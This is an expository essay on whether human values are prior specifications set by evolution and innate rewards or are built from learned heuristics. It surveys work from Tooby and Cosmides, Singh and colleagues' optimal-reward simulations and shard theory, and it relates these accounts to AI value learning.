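# Where Human Values Come From: Prior Specifications or Products of Learned Heuristics

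## What the dispute is about

Human values are the things people care about for their own sake and that influence their choices, such as friendship, fairness or freedom from pain. Philosophers and psychologists have long disagreed about where these values come from, and researchers who want to build artificial agents that share them have joined the argument. On a specification-first account, values (or at least the criteria that determine them) come before the habits that serve them. On a heuristics-first account, people build their values out of habits, likings and expectations they already have.

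A woman who loves wild nature might spend her free weekends in forests, give money to stop a developer draining a marsh, and be sorry to hear that someone had paved a valley she will never visit. One explanation is that she inherited this love from ancestors who ate better and left more children because they were drawn to fertile land with water. Rathmann, Korpela and Stojakowits defend a version of this explanation in *Pleistocene Hypothesis*, arguing that human groups gradually developed lasting preferences for landscapes that helped them survive. The other explanation is that her love of wild places grew out of many small childhood pleasures, such as picnics, the smell of pine at the start of the holidays, and her father's praise for knowing the birds. The interviews behind *Implications of disparities in social and built environment antecedents to adult nature engagement* lean towards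 the childhood explanation, since the places people had known early seemed to shape their idea of nature permanently. But interviewees who lived inland also repeatedly mentioned a longing for water, which fits the ancestral explanation about as well.

Part of the quarrel between these stories is real, and part of it comes from two loose words, "values" and "prior".

### Five things that go by the name "values"

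Evolutionary fitness, the effect of a trait on the survival and reproduction of offspring and relatives, is at most a design specification, meaning what a mind is selected or built to achieve, fixed before the mind learns anything. People sometimes claim that humans "really" value spreading their genes, but as Sotala (2016) points out in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, no organism can observe what its actions do to its lifetime fitness, so none can pursue fitness directly. Organisms need a stand-in that they can sense.

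The stand-in is reward, a term from reinforcement learning, which studies how an agent can learn by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible in an unfamiliar environment. After each action, the agent enters a new situation and receives a number, the reward, and it becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to high numbers. The reward function is the rule that assigns these numbers to situations. In the brain, genes specify some of its components, the innate drives, such as pain being bad.

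Fitness and reward can come apart even when selection has done its work perfectly. Sotala takes a formal definition from Singh and colleagues: the optimal reward function is the one that gives the agents who have it the highest expected fitness across the environments they may meet,

$$r^* = \arg\max_{r}\; \mathbb{E}_{e}\,[F(h)],$$

where $e$ is an environment, $h$ is the history of an agent with reward function $r$ living in $e$, and $F$ scores that history for fitness. Singh and colleagues simulated agents that could do nothing for their fitness in the first half of their lives. The best reward function still paid them in that half, for practising simple behaviours that they would need later. In other words it paid them to play. An agent like that enjoys play for its own sake, although play earned its place in the reward function by what came after.

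A value function is a learned estimate of how much reward will follow from a situation. In the usual notation,

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t) \;\middle|\; s_0 = s\right],$$

where $r(s_t)$ is the reward $t$ steps from now and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose that reaching a mountain lake gives the hiker a reward of 10, that nothing else on the walk gives any, and that $\gamma$ is 0.9. Then the ridge one step before the lake has a value of 9 and the car park two steps before it has a value of 8.1. The estimate spreads backwards from the reward to whatever reliably leads there.

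Often, though, "values" means something more like ideas that attract or repel us, such as "wilderness", "home" or "honesty". *Value systematization* uses the word this way, for concepts that an agent finds desirable in themselves. The hiker had to learn the concept of "wilderness", and it attracts her.

Finally, there are principles that a person endorses on reflection, such as that wild places deserve protection whether or not anyone enjoys them. In the forum thread *What's the Relationship Between "Human Values" and the Brain's Reward System?*, Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, distinguishes everything a person wants from what she would name if asked about her deepest values, perhaps after time to think. In an example from the same thread, two brothers smoke and both want to quit, but only one succeeds and the other smokes until he dies. The brothers had opposite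 values about cigarettes if judged by what they did, but the same values if judged by what they would have said.

Researchers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, often skip these distinctions. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and judged that 79% neither define nor describe what values are, and that 82% use preferences in place of values. I would treat the exact figures with caution. The annotators agreed only about 75% of the time on whether a paper defines value, and the sample was built from four seed papers, most of them about training models on human preferences, which made a high count for preferences likely. But loose usage is easy to find, even in papers that define the word. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement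 Learning* (2026), for example, adopts the definition "human abstract concepts that guide behaviour", which covers both principles and charged concepts and does not require that anyone care about them for their own sake.

### Sotala's definition

Sotala criticizes preferences as black boxes. In economics, a preference is whatever turns a set of options into a choice, regardless of the reasons behind it. He cites an experiment in which children point at either a tray with five treats or a tray with two, knowing that they will get the other tray. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with five. A theory that infers values from choices would imply that these children want fewer treats.

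His alternative starts with a learner that can get a reward for some action in situation A, which four other situations each lead to. The learner does well to treat those four alike, so Sotala expects it to form a common concept for them. He gives a small-scale example, an agent that DeepMind trained to play Atari games. Its network had similar representations for Space Invaders screens that looked different but had similar expected scores, and different representations for screens that looked alike but had different expected scores. He defines human values as mental representations that encode the brain's value function by carrying an affective charge, a feeling of good or bad that shifts with context. For example, rats normally dislike very salty water, but when they are short of salt they want it even before they have tasted it in that state.

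Of the five meanings, the definition picks out the learned concept that attracts or repels. The concept's charge encodes the value function and came from rewards, and fitness explains why those rewards exist. A reflective principle counts as a value only if the person has come to feel something about it.

I think the definition has trouble with the words "for its own sake", because a value function counts means and ends together. The car park scores 8.1, though nobody values it for its own sake. Sotala answers by calling a value intrinsic if it would keep its appeal after the original reward stopped, and instrumental if the appeal would fade, but the definition alone does not settle which concepts would keep their appeal. In the formal model of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025), a person's ends are her reward function, and the value function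 mixes means in with them. So two careful papers share a vocabulary but place what people ultimately care about differently, Sotala's in the value function and the other in the reward function. Sotala calls his definition preliminary and not yet specific enough to make new predictions.

### Four senses of "prior"

To call values "prior" to habits can mean that they come earlier in a person's life, or that they come earlier in the order of design, because selection settled them before the person was born. It can also mean that the habits exist because of the values, or that the values justify what the person does and are what she appeals to when asked for a reason.

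Her love of nature comes out differently on each. In timing, it seems to develop late. *The gradual development of the preference for natural environments* (Meidenbauer, Stenfors and colleagues, 2019) found that children aged 4 to 11 do not share the adult preference for natural over built scenes when the pictures are matched for visual appeal. According to the World Economic Forum (2019), the children's preferences were unrelated to how much time they spent in nature, which is a problem for the simplest version of the childhood story. UChicago News reports that older children's preferences increasingly mirrored their parents'.

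A preference that appears late in life could still be specified in advance, as beards and wisdom teeth are. Some evidence does point to an inborn preference. Balling and Falk (1982) showed people slides of different natural landscapes and asked how much they would like to live in or visit them. Elementary schoolchildren preferred savanna to all the others, while people from mid-adolescence on liked more familiar natural landscapes just as well. Balling and Falk claimed only "limited support" for an inborn preference. Their result is compatible with Meidenbauer's, because preferring savanna to forest is different from preferring forest to a street.

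In *People's desire to be in nature and how they experience it are partially heritable*, Chang, Cox and colleagues (2022) compared identical twins, who share all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half, in a sample of 2,306 people in Britain. They estimated the heritability of "nature orientation", roughly the desire to be in nature, at 46% (95% confidence interval 26% to 67%). Experiences particular to each twin, together with measurement error, accounted for more than half of the variation. Shared upbringing accounted for almost none, though the twins were about 60 years old on average and their parents' influence may have faded. Heritability measures differences between people, so the 46% is not the share of one person's love of nature that was inherited. If everyone had exactly the same inborn pull towards green valleys, its heritability would be zero. Chang and colleagues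 also note that people can inherit a leaning towards a trait and still learn it.

Fukano and Soga (2024), in *Greenery hypothesis*, draw a related distinction between the proximate causes of people's responses to nature, which are how those responses work in a living person, and the ultimate causes, which are the evolutionary history behind them. Researchers understand the proximate causes better. Many claims that values come first are about ultimate causes. *The Gift We Give To Tomorrow*, for instance, holds that parental love, romance and honour bear the "design signature" of natural selection, and this could be true even if every child has to learn what honour is.

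Her love of wild places is late in time and possibly early in design. If the picnics and the birds did produce it, then it is derived in explanation, because it came from simpler pleasures. It is still basic in justification. She defends the marsh because she loves wild places, and she does not defend that love by mentioning Pleistocene diets. If she learned that the savanna story was false, she would have no reason to cancel her donation.

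So the two camps can talk past each other, with one discussing design and the other discussing time. They still disagree about how much the specification contains. It may already pick out something like wilderness, with experience adding details such as the local trees. Or it may contain only things like thirst, comfort and curiosity, and people learn their other values.

### Habits, summaries and new places

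A world model is an agent's learned representation of how things are and what leads to what, such as the hiker's sense that dark clouds over the ridge mean rain by noon. A heuristic is a learned or inherited tendency to act a particular way in a given kind of situation without calculating the consequences, like turning uphill when the path forks. Statisticians also use "prior" as a noun, for an expectation that a learner brings to new evidence. For example, the hiker expects an unfamiliar forest to be pleasant before she has seen it. She could have such a prior whether or not her values came first.

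Compression replaces many particular facts or rules with a shorter description that reproduces them, exactly or nearly. Someone who likes 200 places could list them all, or she could keep the rule "wild, and with water" plus a dozen exceptions. The rule shortens the description if it and its exceptions together are shorter than the list. If she drops the exceptions, the description becomes shorter still but gets twelve places wrong. *Value systematization* describes people's values changing in much this way, as they replace existing beliefs with simpler ones that cover new cases better.

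Transfer is the use of something learned in one situation in a new one. If she flies to a desert for the first time, the list of 200 places is no help, but "wild, and with water" gives half an answer. Sotala gives an example from law. American landowners once owned everything above their land to an indefinite height. After the aeroplane arrived, Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1946. A bare record of landowners' preferences would not have been enough to work out how to extend the old rule, which required knowing what ownership was for.

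### The main answers, and why builders of AI care

The positions run roughly as follows.

- Values are the specification that selection or a designer sets for a mind, and habits are means of meeting it; *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* looks for a definition of human values on this side.
- Values grow out of heuristics that an agent already has and later compresses into principles, as *Value Formation* proposes and as shard theory, which traces values to context-triggered influences left by past rewards, holds in its own way.
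- Genes cannot describe "wilderness", but they can supply innate drives that steer what a person comes to love.
- Values are mainly concepts that people learn through language and only later bind to behaviour, the view of Beren Millidge (2023), in *Computational anatomy of human values*.
- People read a goal into their own past behaviour and then adopt it, a hypothesis that *Do humans derive values from fictitious imputed coherence?* (2022) sets out.
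- There may be no definite value until someone asks, since, as *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value* reports, the same person can value an item at $10 or at $30 depending on an earlier question about a random price.

Anyone who wants an artificial agent to learn human values has to choose which of the five meanings it should look for, and a wrong choice can have serious consequences. Marklund and colleagues imagine an assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. If she likes vegetables, it should cook more of them. If she dislikes them and eats them for her health, it should look for healthier ice cream. Alice makes the same choice in both cases, and common methods of learning rewards from choices tend to assign value to the vegetables themselves, even when they are only a means to health.

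Marklund and colleagues then build a toy world to see how much harm this does. It has three states: a common state with reward 0 where the agent gets stuck for a long time, a stepping stone with reward $-1$, and a goal with a large reward $M$ that sends the agent back to the common state. The best policy is to cross the stepping stone to the goal. But if the agent's learned reward wrongly assigns $M/20$ to the stepping stone, and the wait in the common state is long enough, staying on the stepping stone forever looks better than going round again. The agent then receives $-1$ at every step, which is the worst possible result in that world. They prove this only for the toy world, but they expect the same problem wherever the best states are hard to revisit and the agent can easily stay in a state that is bad in itself but useful as a means.

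The origin of values matters as well as their definition, because it affects what an artificial agent would need to have in common with people. Quintin Pope, interviewed on the podcast AXRP (2023), reasons from the similarity between AI training and human learning within a lifetime, so he treats the way people form values as a guide to what training might produce. *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* looks to evolution instead, and argues that an AI can learn human values only because evolution shaped motivation through a few narrow channels. In a discussion of *the big picture of alignment talk part 1*, one participant objects to the idea that genes alone generate human values, citing the difference between Stone Age values and modern ones. If that objection is right, an engineer who copied every innate drive perfectly would still not know whether the result would have Stone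 Age values or modern ones.

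## Values as the specification a mind is built to meet

### What experience leaves out

The hiker can watch a developer drain a marsh and see the ducks leave. From this she can learn that ducks need standing water, and after seeing enough marshes drained she could predict the day they leave. But she cannot observe that their leaving is bad. She must already have that judgement or derive it from other judgements she has.

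This gap is the basis of the strongest argument that values come first. Tooby, Cosmides and Barrett (2005), in *Resolving the Debate on Innate Ideas*, present it as a problem of learnability. In their sense, an ability is learnable if the learner's procedures, applied to what the environment supplies, would actually produce it. Anyone who claims that people learn something must therefore specify the procedures and inputs and show that they produce the ability. The linguist Noam Chomsky had argued along these lines that children need some inborn knowledge to acquire grammar. Tooby and colleagues accept his argument, but they think it failed to win people over because grammar seems to be present in the speech that children hear, so a sceptic can always hope that a cleverer learner would find it there. They chose value as their example because they wanted something that people acquire but that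 is not in the environment to be found.

1. The value of an outcome is not a property of things in the world. The same infant is something to care for to one animal, a meal to another, a home to a parasite and an obstacle to a fourth.
2. The senses respond only to what is in the world, so they do not deliver value.
3. General-purpose learning procedures, such as logic, association and induction, have only the senses' deliveries to work on.
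4. Animals do rank outcomes, and they would soon starve or poison themselves if they did not.
5. So at least part of the ranking comes from the way the animal develops, and not from what it experiences.

Tooby and colleagues credit the idea to David Hume, who held that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. Hume was writing about logical inference, and learning is not logical inference, so citing him does not settle the matter. The example of the infant supports the idea better, because if four species treat the same infant in four ways, the infant alone cannot explain the difference.

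This account is consistent with people learning most of what they value. An animal that likes one thing can come to like whatever leads to it, just as the value of the mountain lake spread back to the car park. But the process has to start with something the animal already values. Tooby and colleagues conclude that there must be an irreducible core of inborn valuations, and that the only sensible debate is about how large it is. By "inborn" they mean that a valuation develops reliably across the species' normal range of environments, so an inborn value can appear late in life.

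The hiker might have learned from other people what to want, but only if she already had some inborn preference or tendency. Her father's praise for knowing the birds might have taught her to care about birds, but praise works only on a child who already wants it, and Tooby and colleagues put a preference for approval over disapproval in the core. If she instead copied him, whether or not he praised her, she needed an inborn tendency to copy.

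A tendency to copy, though, is a heuristic, not a value. Tooby and colleagues write that the mind must add "value or its regulatory equivalents", and a reflex could be such an equivalent. A newborn, for example, can turn and suck when something touches its cheek without wanting milk. The five steps rule out a mind that begins with only general-purpose learning, but they do not show that the mind begins with anything it cares about for its own sake. A defender of the heuristics-first account could therefore accept all five and hold that the core consists of inherited heuristics.

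### How large the core is

Tooby and colleagues estimate the size of the core by asking which choices could share a criterion. A program that judged food by its kindness, or friends by their flavour and calories, would choose badly, so food and friendship need separate entries. They propose starting with the shortest possible list and adding an entry only when the existing ones, together with known ways of deriving new values from old, cannot produce human behaviour. Feeding and sex each need an entry, but walking does not, because animals walk to reach other things. Something must still weigh effort, since a person may walk ten feet for a reward but not ten miles.

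They expect the finished list to be long, with entries for parenting, incest, disease, snakes, habitats and scores of other things. They also argue that each entry requires a rudimentary concept, since an animal cannot prefer to keep snakes at a distance unless it can detect them, if only by a crude cue. How a crude cue could attach a drive to a rich adult concept is a separate problem. They cite children's fears as evidence that the core has definite content. Children in American cities often fear snakes, spiders and the dark, but rarely fear the things that actually hurt them, such as cars, stoves and stairs.

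The fears are hard to explain if children learn every fear from local dangers, but they are weaker support for a core with scores of entries. Whether something needs its own entry depends on which ways of deriving values psychologists know about, so a better theory of learning could shorten the list. Tooby and colleagues themselves say that the field has made little progress on the inventory in a century, and they blame researchers who call a motive "acquired" without saying how or from what.

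### The best reward for a limited learner

The learnability argument gives no way to tell which valuations an animal should start with. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turn that into a problem with a definite answer. Their definition of the optimal reward function has already appeared in a shortened form, which left out the learner. In full it is

$$r_A^* = \arg\max_{r_A \in R_A}\; \mathbb{E}_{E \sim \mathcal{E}}\,[F(h)].$$

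As before, $F$ scores the fitness of the agent's history $h$, and the score is averaged over environments $E$ drawn from a set $\mathcal{E}$. The new terms are $A$, a particular learner with its own memory and way of learning, and $R_A$, the set of reward functions it could have. Because the problem includes the learner, two learners in the same world can have different best reward functions.

Singh and colleagues then looked for the best rewards in a simulated world of 6 by 6 squares, which walls with gaps divide into four rooms. Their agents used Q-learning, a standard method in which the agent keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of how much reward will follow from taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each step it updates the estimate:

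$$Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\left[r_t + \gamma \max_b Q(s_{t+1},b)\right].$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far one experience shifts the estimate, and $\gamma$, which discounts later rewards, was 0.99. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally tries one at random. It learns only from $r$, and fitness is not part of the update.

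In one experiment, food is in one corner of the grid and water in another, and the corners differ from one environment to the next. Eating makes the agent not hungry for one step, which adds one point of fitness. Drinking adds nothing, but a thirsty agent cannot eat, and after a drink thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 at each step. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. The best one assigned these rewards:

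| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The top row matters most because the agents are hungry nearly all the time. A hungry agent loses 0.04 more per step if it is also thirsty, although thirst does not itself reduce fitness. Every reward function that beat the best purely fitness-based one included a penalty for thirst, and the results peaked sharply at a penalty of 0.04. When the reward for not being thirsty was too large, the agents stayed hydrated but did not eat often enough.

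If an agent knew its world perfectly and could plan without limit, no reward would serve it better than fitness itself. These agents start out knowing nothing. An agent rewarded only for eating has to stumble on water, reach food at least five moves away before thirst returns (on average, ten steps after drinking), and then learn over many repetitions that drinking helped. A penalty for thirst gives drinking value immediately. Given endless time, Q-learning would find the best behaviour from the reward for eating alone, so the penalty helps because the agents' lives are short. *Strong Mitigation*, by Bratman, Singh and colleagues, describes the same problem from the point of view of a designer choosing an agent's reward, and reports that a good choice can partly make up for limited computing power.

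In this world, the value of water follows logically from the value of food, so the core need not list water any more than it need list walking. Selection would still favour an agent that dislikes thirst from the start. The core that evolution provides is therefore likely to be larger than the smallest one from which an animal could eventually learn everything else, and an animal will want some things for their own sake that selection favoured only as means to something else.

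Play is an example. The agents mentioned earlier, which enjoyed practising before it could do them any good, lived in a grid with two boxes. An agent that opened a box had one step to eat the food before it escaped. In half of the experiment, there was no food for the first 10,000 of 20,000 steps. The best of about 54,000 reward functions gave −0.05 for being hungry, but only −0.01 if a box was half open, so opening a box reduced the penalty even when the box was empty. (Not being hungry earned 0.3 with one box open and 0.5 with both.) When the food arrived, these agents were already opening boxes, and they gained fitness at a nearly constant rate from then on. Agents with the best fitness-based reward had to start learning to open boxes at that point.

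Singh and colleagues conclude from the two experiments that the reward function captures what is the same in every environment, for instance that water helps. The value function, which each agent learns for itself, captures what is specific to its own environment, such as which corner the water is in. If people work like this, the hiker could have inherited a pull towards water and greenery, which stayed useful for thousands of generations, but not her love of one particular valley.

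The simulations show what the best reward function would be, but not that natural selection would find it. Singh and colleagues wrote the fitness function themselves and tested every candidate reward function. They also chose which features a reward could depend on, so a penalty for thirst was possible only because they had given the agent a thirst variable.

### Leaving the search to selection

Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, earlier asked whether learning could happen with natural selection as the only feedback. In their artificial world, organisms inherited an evaluation network that judged how good the current situation was. Its judgements trained an action network, which chose what to do. The programmers supplied no rewards. An organism that inherited a poor evaluation network would learn to behave badly, and selection would tend to remove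 it.

Ackley and Littman tested learning and evolution separately and in combination. The combination did best at producing well-adapted populations that survived to the end of the simulation. They also ran one of these successful populations far beyond the original time limit to see whether it would remain stable.

This is a very literal model of the specification-first account, since selection produces the standard, which then shapes the habits. It also suggests that the standard can contain more than drives. Singh and colleagues note that Ackley and Littman directly evolved secondary rewards, the kind of estimate that an agent in the grid world had to learn. An organism could then inherit the judgement that a certain sort of place is promising, as well as the judgement that eating is good. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the evaluation network. It shows that learning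 helps an evolving population, but learning might also help a mind that inherited only useful reflexes and then refined them.

### Human values as adaptations

In *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, Roger Dearnaley applies this way of thinking to people. He defines human values as the evolved adaptations that shape which outcomes people, as social animals, prefer. His examples of things people value include flowers, seashores, temperatures around 75°F, truth, and freedom within limits. Some of these preferences serve a person's own fitness and that of her relatives, while others are evolved compromises that let people live in groups. For example, a person may want all the money in every bank in town but also accept that most of it is not hers.

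In Dearnaley's account, these adaptations give only a partial ordering, which ranks some pairs of outcomes and leaves others unranked. Suppose outcome A ranks above both B and C, but B and C are not ranked against each other. A utility function, which gives every outcome a number, could fit this ordering by scoring A, B and C as 3, 2 and 1 or as 3, 1 and 2. He thinks killing everyone is clearly wrong by our evolved intuitions, but that those intuitions have little or no bearing on the geography of Jupiter's moons, and that they leave societies room to differ on matters such as individual freedom against social cohesion. Some of that variation may itself be an adaptation. If people who grow up while their society is in danger reliably put more weight on cohesion, he would count that conditional preference as a human value.

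One commenter objects that evolved preferences conflict daily, that they include ambition and tribal loyalty, and that concern for all of humanity is a late and strange development. Dearnaley answers the point about conflict by limiting his definition to what the great majority of people share. On the scope of concern, he argues that people evolved to treat every member of their society fairly, and that in a world of global trade this means everyone. But the adaptation, if there is one, is fairness within a group. People have to learn who belongs to the group, and they have disagreed about it for most of recorded history, so the scope of concern, which matters most here, does not come from the specification.

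Sugar is a harder case for him. People evolved to love it, and it now makes many of them ill. Should someone who wants to respect human values respect the craving, or the preferences people would have if they had evolved in a world of supermarkets? Dearnaley says that evolutionary psychology does not really answer this, and he reasonably falls back on what people would want if they knew more and thought longer. This means that although adaptations come first in the design of a mind, they do not settle which values are justified. He also acknowledges that much of the field consists of plausible stories that nobody has tested, so he offers a definition of human values but not yet a description of them.

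Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, begins with the difference between living and non-living things. He counts any systematic preference among options as a value, not only what someone cares about for its own sake. A thirsty animal will travel a long way to find water, while a river that runs dry does nothing to refill itself. Heylighen explains this difference by autopoiesis, or self-production. A living thing constantly rebuilds its own parts, and it dies if the process stops. Some conditions help the process and others threaten it, and he takes this to be the origin of good and bad. He considers even a cell membrane a primitive value system, because it lets food in and keeps toxins out.

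The psychologist Donald Campbell proposed this mechanism and called it a vicarious selector, a process inside the organism that stands in for natural selection and acts earlier. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry before the poison can kill it. Taste is an imperfect guide, since some poisonous fruit is sweet, but natural selection removes organisms that systematically make the same mistake, and over time it adds selectors that correct the earlier ones. The later selectors tend to detect danger earlier. Pain makes a person pull back from a thorn bush, while sight lets her avoid touching it. In humans, learned associations, concepts and social norms add another layer of selectors.

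Heylighen insists that these selectors never add up to a single number, whereas the agents of Singh and colleagues learn only from such a number. Tooby and colleagues think the valuation system is rich and varied but must feed a simpler system that reduces everything to one scale, because an animal cannot be in two places at once and has to choose. A ranking would not be enough, because animals switch from one course of action to another when the odds change, which requires some measure of how much better one outcome is than another. Heylighen instead proposes a kind of discussion in the brain among evaluators with different priorities. This could explain how a person makes a decision, but it less easily explains how people and other animals weigh a small chance of one good against a large chance of another, as they do all the time.

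His account is most convincing for taste, pain and thirst. He extends it to beauty and fairness by saying that much of our sense of them rests on instincts too old to trace, which may be true but is not evidence for the account. The top layer is also hard to reconcile with a specification-first reading. A norm of celibacy is a learned selector that steers behaviour away from reproduction, and a person can hold it for its own sake. Natural selection may explain why people can adopt norms, but it did not specify this one.

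### If nature hands out no rewards

In *Where does value come from?*, the Oxford experimental psychologists Juechems and Summerfield raise a different objection. They point out that reinforcement learning usually assumes that reward comes from outside, like points in a video game, but outside the laboratory no one supplies such a reward. The taste of an apple and the warmth of an embrace are sensations like any others, and the animal has to work out what they are worth. They call this the reward paradox. They accept that evolution built in some fixed responses, including those for hunger and fatigue. But they doubt that a fixed conversion of sensations into pleasure can explain why a hamburger is worth less to someone who is nervous before an exam, and even less to a committed vegetarian.

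In their alternative, which extends an existing model of bodily needs, the agent compares its current state with a setpoint, the state it wants to be in. Write $\theta_{t,i}$ for its level on dimension $i$ at time $t$, for example hydration, and $\theta^*_i$ for the setpoint on that dimension. The distance to the goal is

$$\delta_t = \left(\sum_i |\theta_{t,i} - \theta^*_i|^k\right)^{1/k},$$

and the reward for a step is the distance it removes, $R_{t+1} = \delta_t - \delta_{t+1}$. The exponent $k$ controls how the needs combine, and $k = 2$ gives ordinary straight-line distance. Take an animal that is 4 units short of water and 3 short of food, so that its distance is 5. One unit of water reduces the distance to about 4.24, for a reward of 0.76. One unit of food reduces it to about 4.47, for a reward of 0.53. The rewards would change if the animal's needs did, with no change in the water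 or the food.

If later rewards count fully, the rewards over a stretch of time add up to the distance at the start minus the distance at the end, so they cancel when the animal returns to its starting distance. An animal that let itself go hungry in order to enjoy eating would gain nothing overall. The animal therefore behaves as if it wanted to be in a certain condition rather than to accumulate reward.

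Juechems and Summerfield suggest that people also acquire setpoints for money, status and moral worth. In one experiment they cite, people ran a virtual zoo and earned money according to the number of lions or elephants, whichever was smaller. Players tended to choose the animal they were short of, and activity in one frontal brain region tracked how much each choice restored the balance. However, players earned more by keeping the numbers balanced, so anyone who only wanted money would have chosen the same way. Juechems and Summerfield also acknowledge evidence against a pure setpoint theory. Animals keep eating after an experimenter has put food directly into their stomachs, and hungry animals drink saccharin water, which does not feed them, so animals seem to like some things regardless of need.

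The reward paradox does not refute the specification-first account of hunger and thirst. Singh and colleagues also hold that all rewards arise inside the animal, for example in its dopamine system, and their penalty for thirst already depends on the state of the agent's body. A setpoint model is another reward function that selection could have produced. Juechems and Summerfield themselves think it safe to assume that the setpoints for food and water are innate. In these cases, the objection places the specification inside the animal rather than in the world, as the learnability argument already did.

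The ambition to become a lawyer is harder to explain. Juechems and Summerfield admit that the explanation is circular if people choose goals for the reward they will bring and reward is progress towards a goal. They consider several solutions. A student might reason from simple needs to more and more complex goals, in which case her ambition would derive from inborn setpoints, as the specification-first account holds. Or her friends might have suggested law. An inborn wish for approval would not explain why she chose it, because other friends would have approved of medicine. Juechems and Summerfield also think that people set their goals in a partly arbitrary way, tied to their sense of who they are, but say they do not know how this works.

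A defender could reply that the specification is whatever inborn machinery lets the student adopt goals. The account would then be true of any creature that adopts goals, whatever those goals were, so it would not help anyone predict that she will come to care about the law, or whether she will still care after her friends lose interest.

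## Values as products of learned heuristics

### The baby and the juice

Shard theory tries to show how caring about a thing could grow out of habits that involve no caring. It starts with a baby who comes to want apple juice, a much simpler case than an ambition to practise law, which has too long a history to trace back to its beginnings. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner published the theory in 2022, when Turner was a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley. According to CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), they built on reinforcement learning and on predictive processing, which treats the brain as a predictor of its own experience. They make three assumptions about the brain.

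1. Genes lay out the cortex on a large scale but leave its local wiring more or less random, so people learn most of what it later does.
2. The brain constantly predicts what it will sense and think next, and adjusts when it is wrong. It builds its world model in this way, without needing any reward.
3. The brain also learns by reinforcement. Genes hard-wire its reward system, and the thoughts and actions that led to a reward become more likely in similar situations.

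Suppose that one of the hard-wired circuits produces a reward whenever a hungry baby tastes sugar. Pope and Turner speculate about what happens next. At first the baby has almost no world model. She happens to pick up a pouch of juice and sip from it, and the sugar triggers a reward. Her brain then strengthens the link between seeing the pouch and reaching for it. Selecting which recent activity to strengthen is called credit assignment. After enough sips, she reflexively reaches for a pouch in the middle of her view, but does nothing if the pouch is behind her.

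Meanwhile her predictions improve, and she begins to keep track of things she cannot see. One day she believes the juice is behind her and happens to turn around. She sees the juice, and her old reflex leads her to drink it. Turning came before the sip, so credit assignment strengthens turning too, but only for situations in which she believes the juice is behind her. A belief about juice now triggers her behavior, whereas before she had to see it.

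By this time she can also predict what her own movements will do. A habit like "if this movement would bring juice into view, make it" leads to rewards in many different rooms, and a crude ability to plan develops from such habits. The juice-shard is the collection of influences that grew from juice rewards, from the first reflex to this crude planning.

Other shards have been growing at the same time, for instance around friendly adults. A baby who kept turning between the juice and her father would reach neither, so learning tends to remove such dithering. Pope and Turner call what replaces it "bidding", which means only that an active juice-shard makes the baby more likely to choose plans that lead to juice according to her world model, and may make her less likely to choose others. The theory does not require a separate part of the brain that wants juice.

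### Why juice and not the reward

Pope and Turner argue that a baby who learns like this comes to want juice itself, not juice as a means to reward. Credit assignment can strengthen only what was happening in her brain before the reward arrived, and that was about juice: seeing the pouch, reaching for it, expecting it to be behind her. She had no concept of a reward circuit. If she acquires one twenty years later, she will already choose plans partly by whether they lead to juice, and stimulating the circuit with an electrode does not lead to juice.

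One family of reinforcement learning methods, called policy gradient methods, shows the point clearly. The agent takes action $a$ in situation $s$ with probability $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, where $\theta$ stands for the adjustable connections inside it. In the simplest version, a reward $R$ changes them by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, R\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s).$$

The last factor is the direction of change that makes the action just taken more likely, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. Suppose the baby's reach depends on a single connection of strength $\theta$, and she reaches with probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. If $\theta$ starts at 0, she reaches half the time. With $\alpha$ and $R$ both equal to 1, one rewarded reach raises the probability to about 62% and a second raises it to about 71%. The reward scales each change, but the result is a stronger tendency to reach, and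 the agent doesn't need to contain any representation of the reward. On AXRP, Pope describes reward as the chisel that shapes a system's values, not as the values themselves.

Nobody knows whether the brain follows this rule. Many learning methods also train a value function, which does represent expected reward. Pope accepts that the brain contains learned evaluators that score a person's thoughts, but he argues that people do not try to maximize the scores. His example is that hardly anyone would want brain surgery that left them convinced that everything in the world was going well. The example is persuasive about what people want before the operation. By the same reasoning, though, someone who had once tried the electrode would have been strongly rewarded for pressing the button, and might then value pressing it.

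### When a habit becomes a value

Pope and Turner call any contextual influence on decisions a value. Pope agreed when Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, asked whether he basically thought of such influences as values. In this sense, the baby's first reflex is already a small value. But a heuristic is also a contextual influence on decisions, so the claim that values are made of heuristics is true almost by definition.

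In the narrower sense, where a value is something an agent cares about for its own sake, the theory has to explain how a reflex turns into caring. We could reasonably say the baby cares about juice once she would find a new way to get it, such as pulling a blanket with the pouch on it, since no reflex covers that case. The theory then makes substantial claims that could be false: the baby has habits before she cares about anything, she comes to care about juice and not reward, and how much she cares depends on the situation.

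The phrase "for its own sake" is still ambiguous. Sotala would call the baby's liking for juice intrinsic only if it persisted after the original reward stopped. If her parents switched to a sugar-free drink that looked the same, the shard would probably weaken over time, which makes the juice look instrumental. Pope and Turner could reply that the baby has no further goal in mind. Reward maintains her liking, but she does not reason from reward to juice, and only that kind of reasoning would make juice a means for her. This is a good reply, but it implies that a value can be intrinsic and still depend on continued reward.

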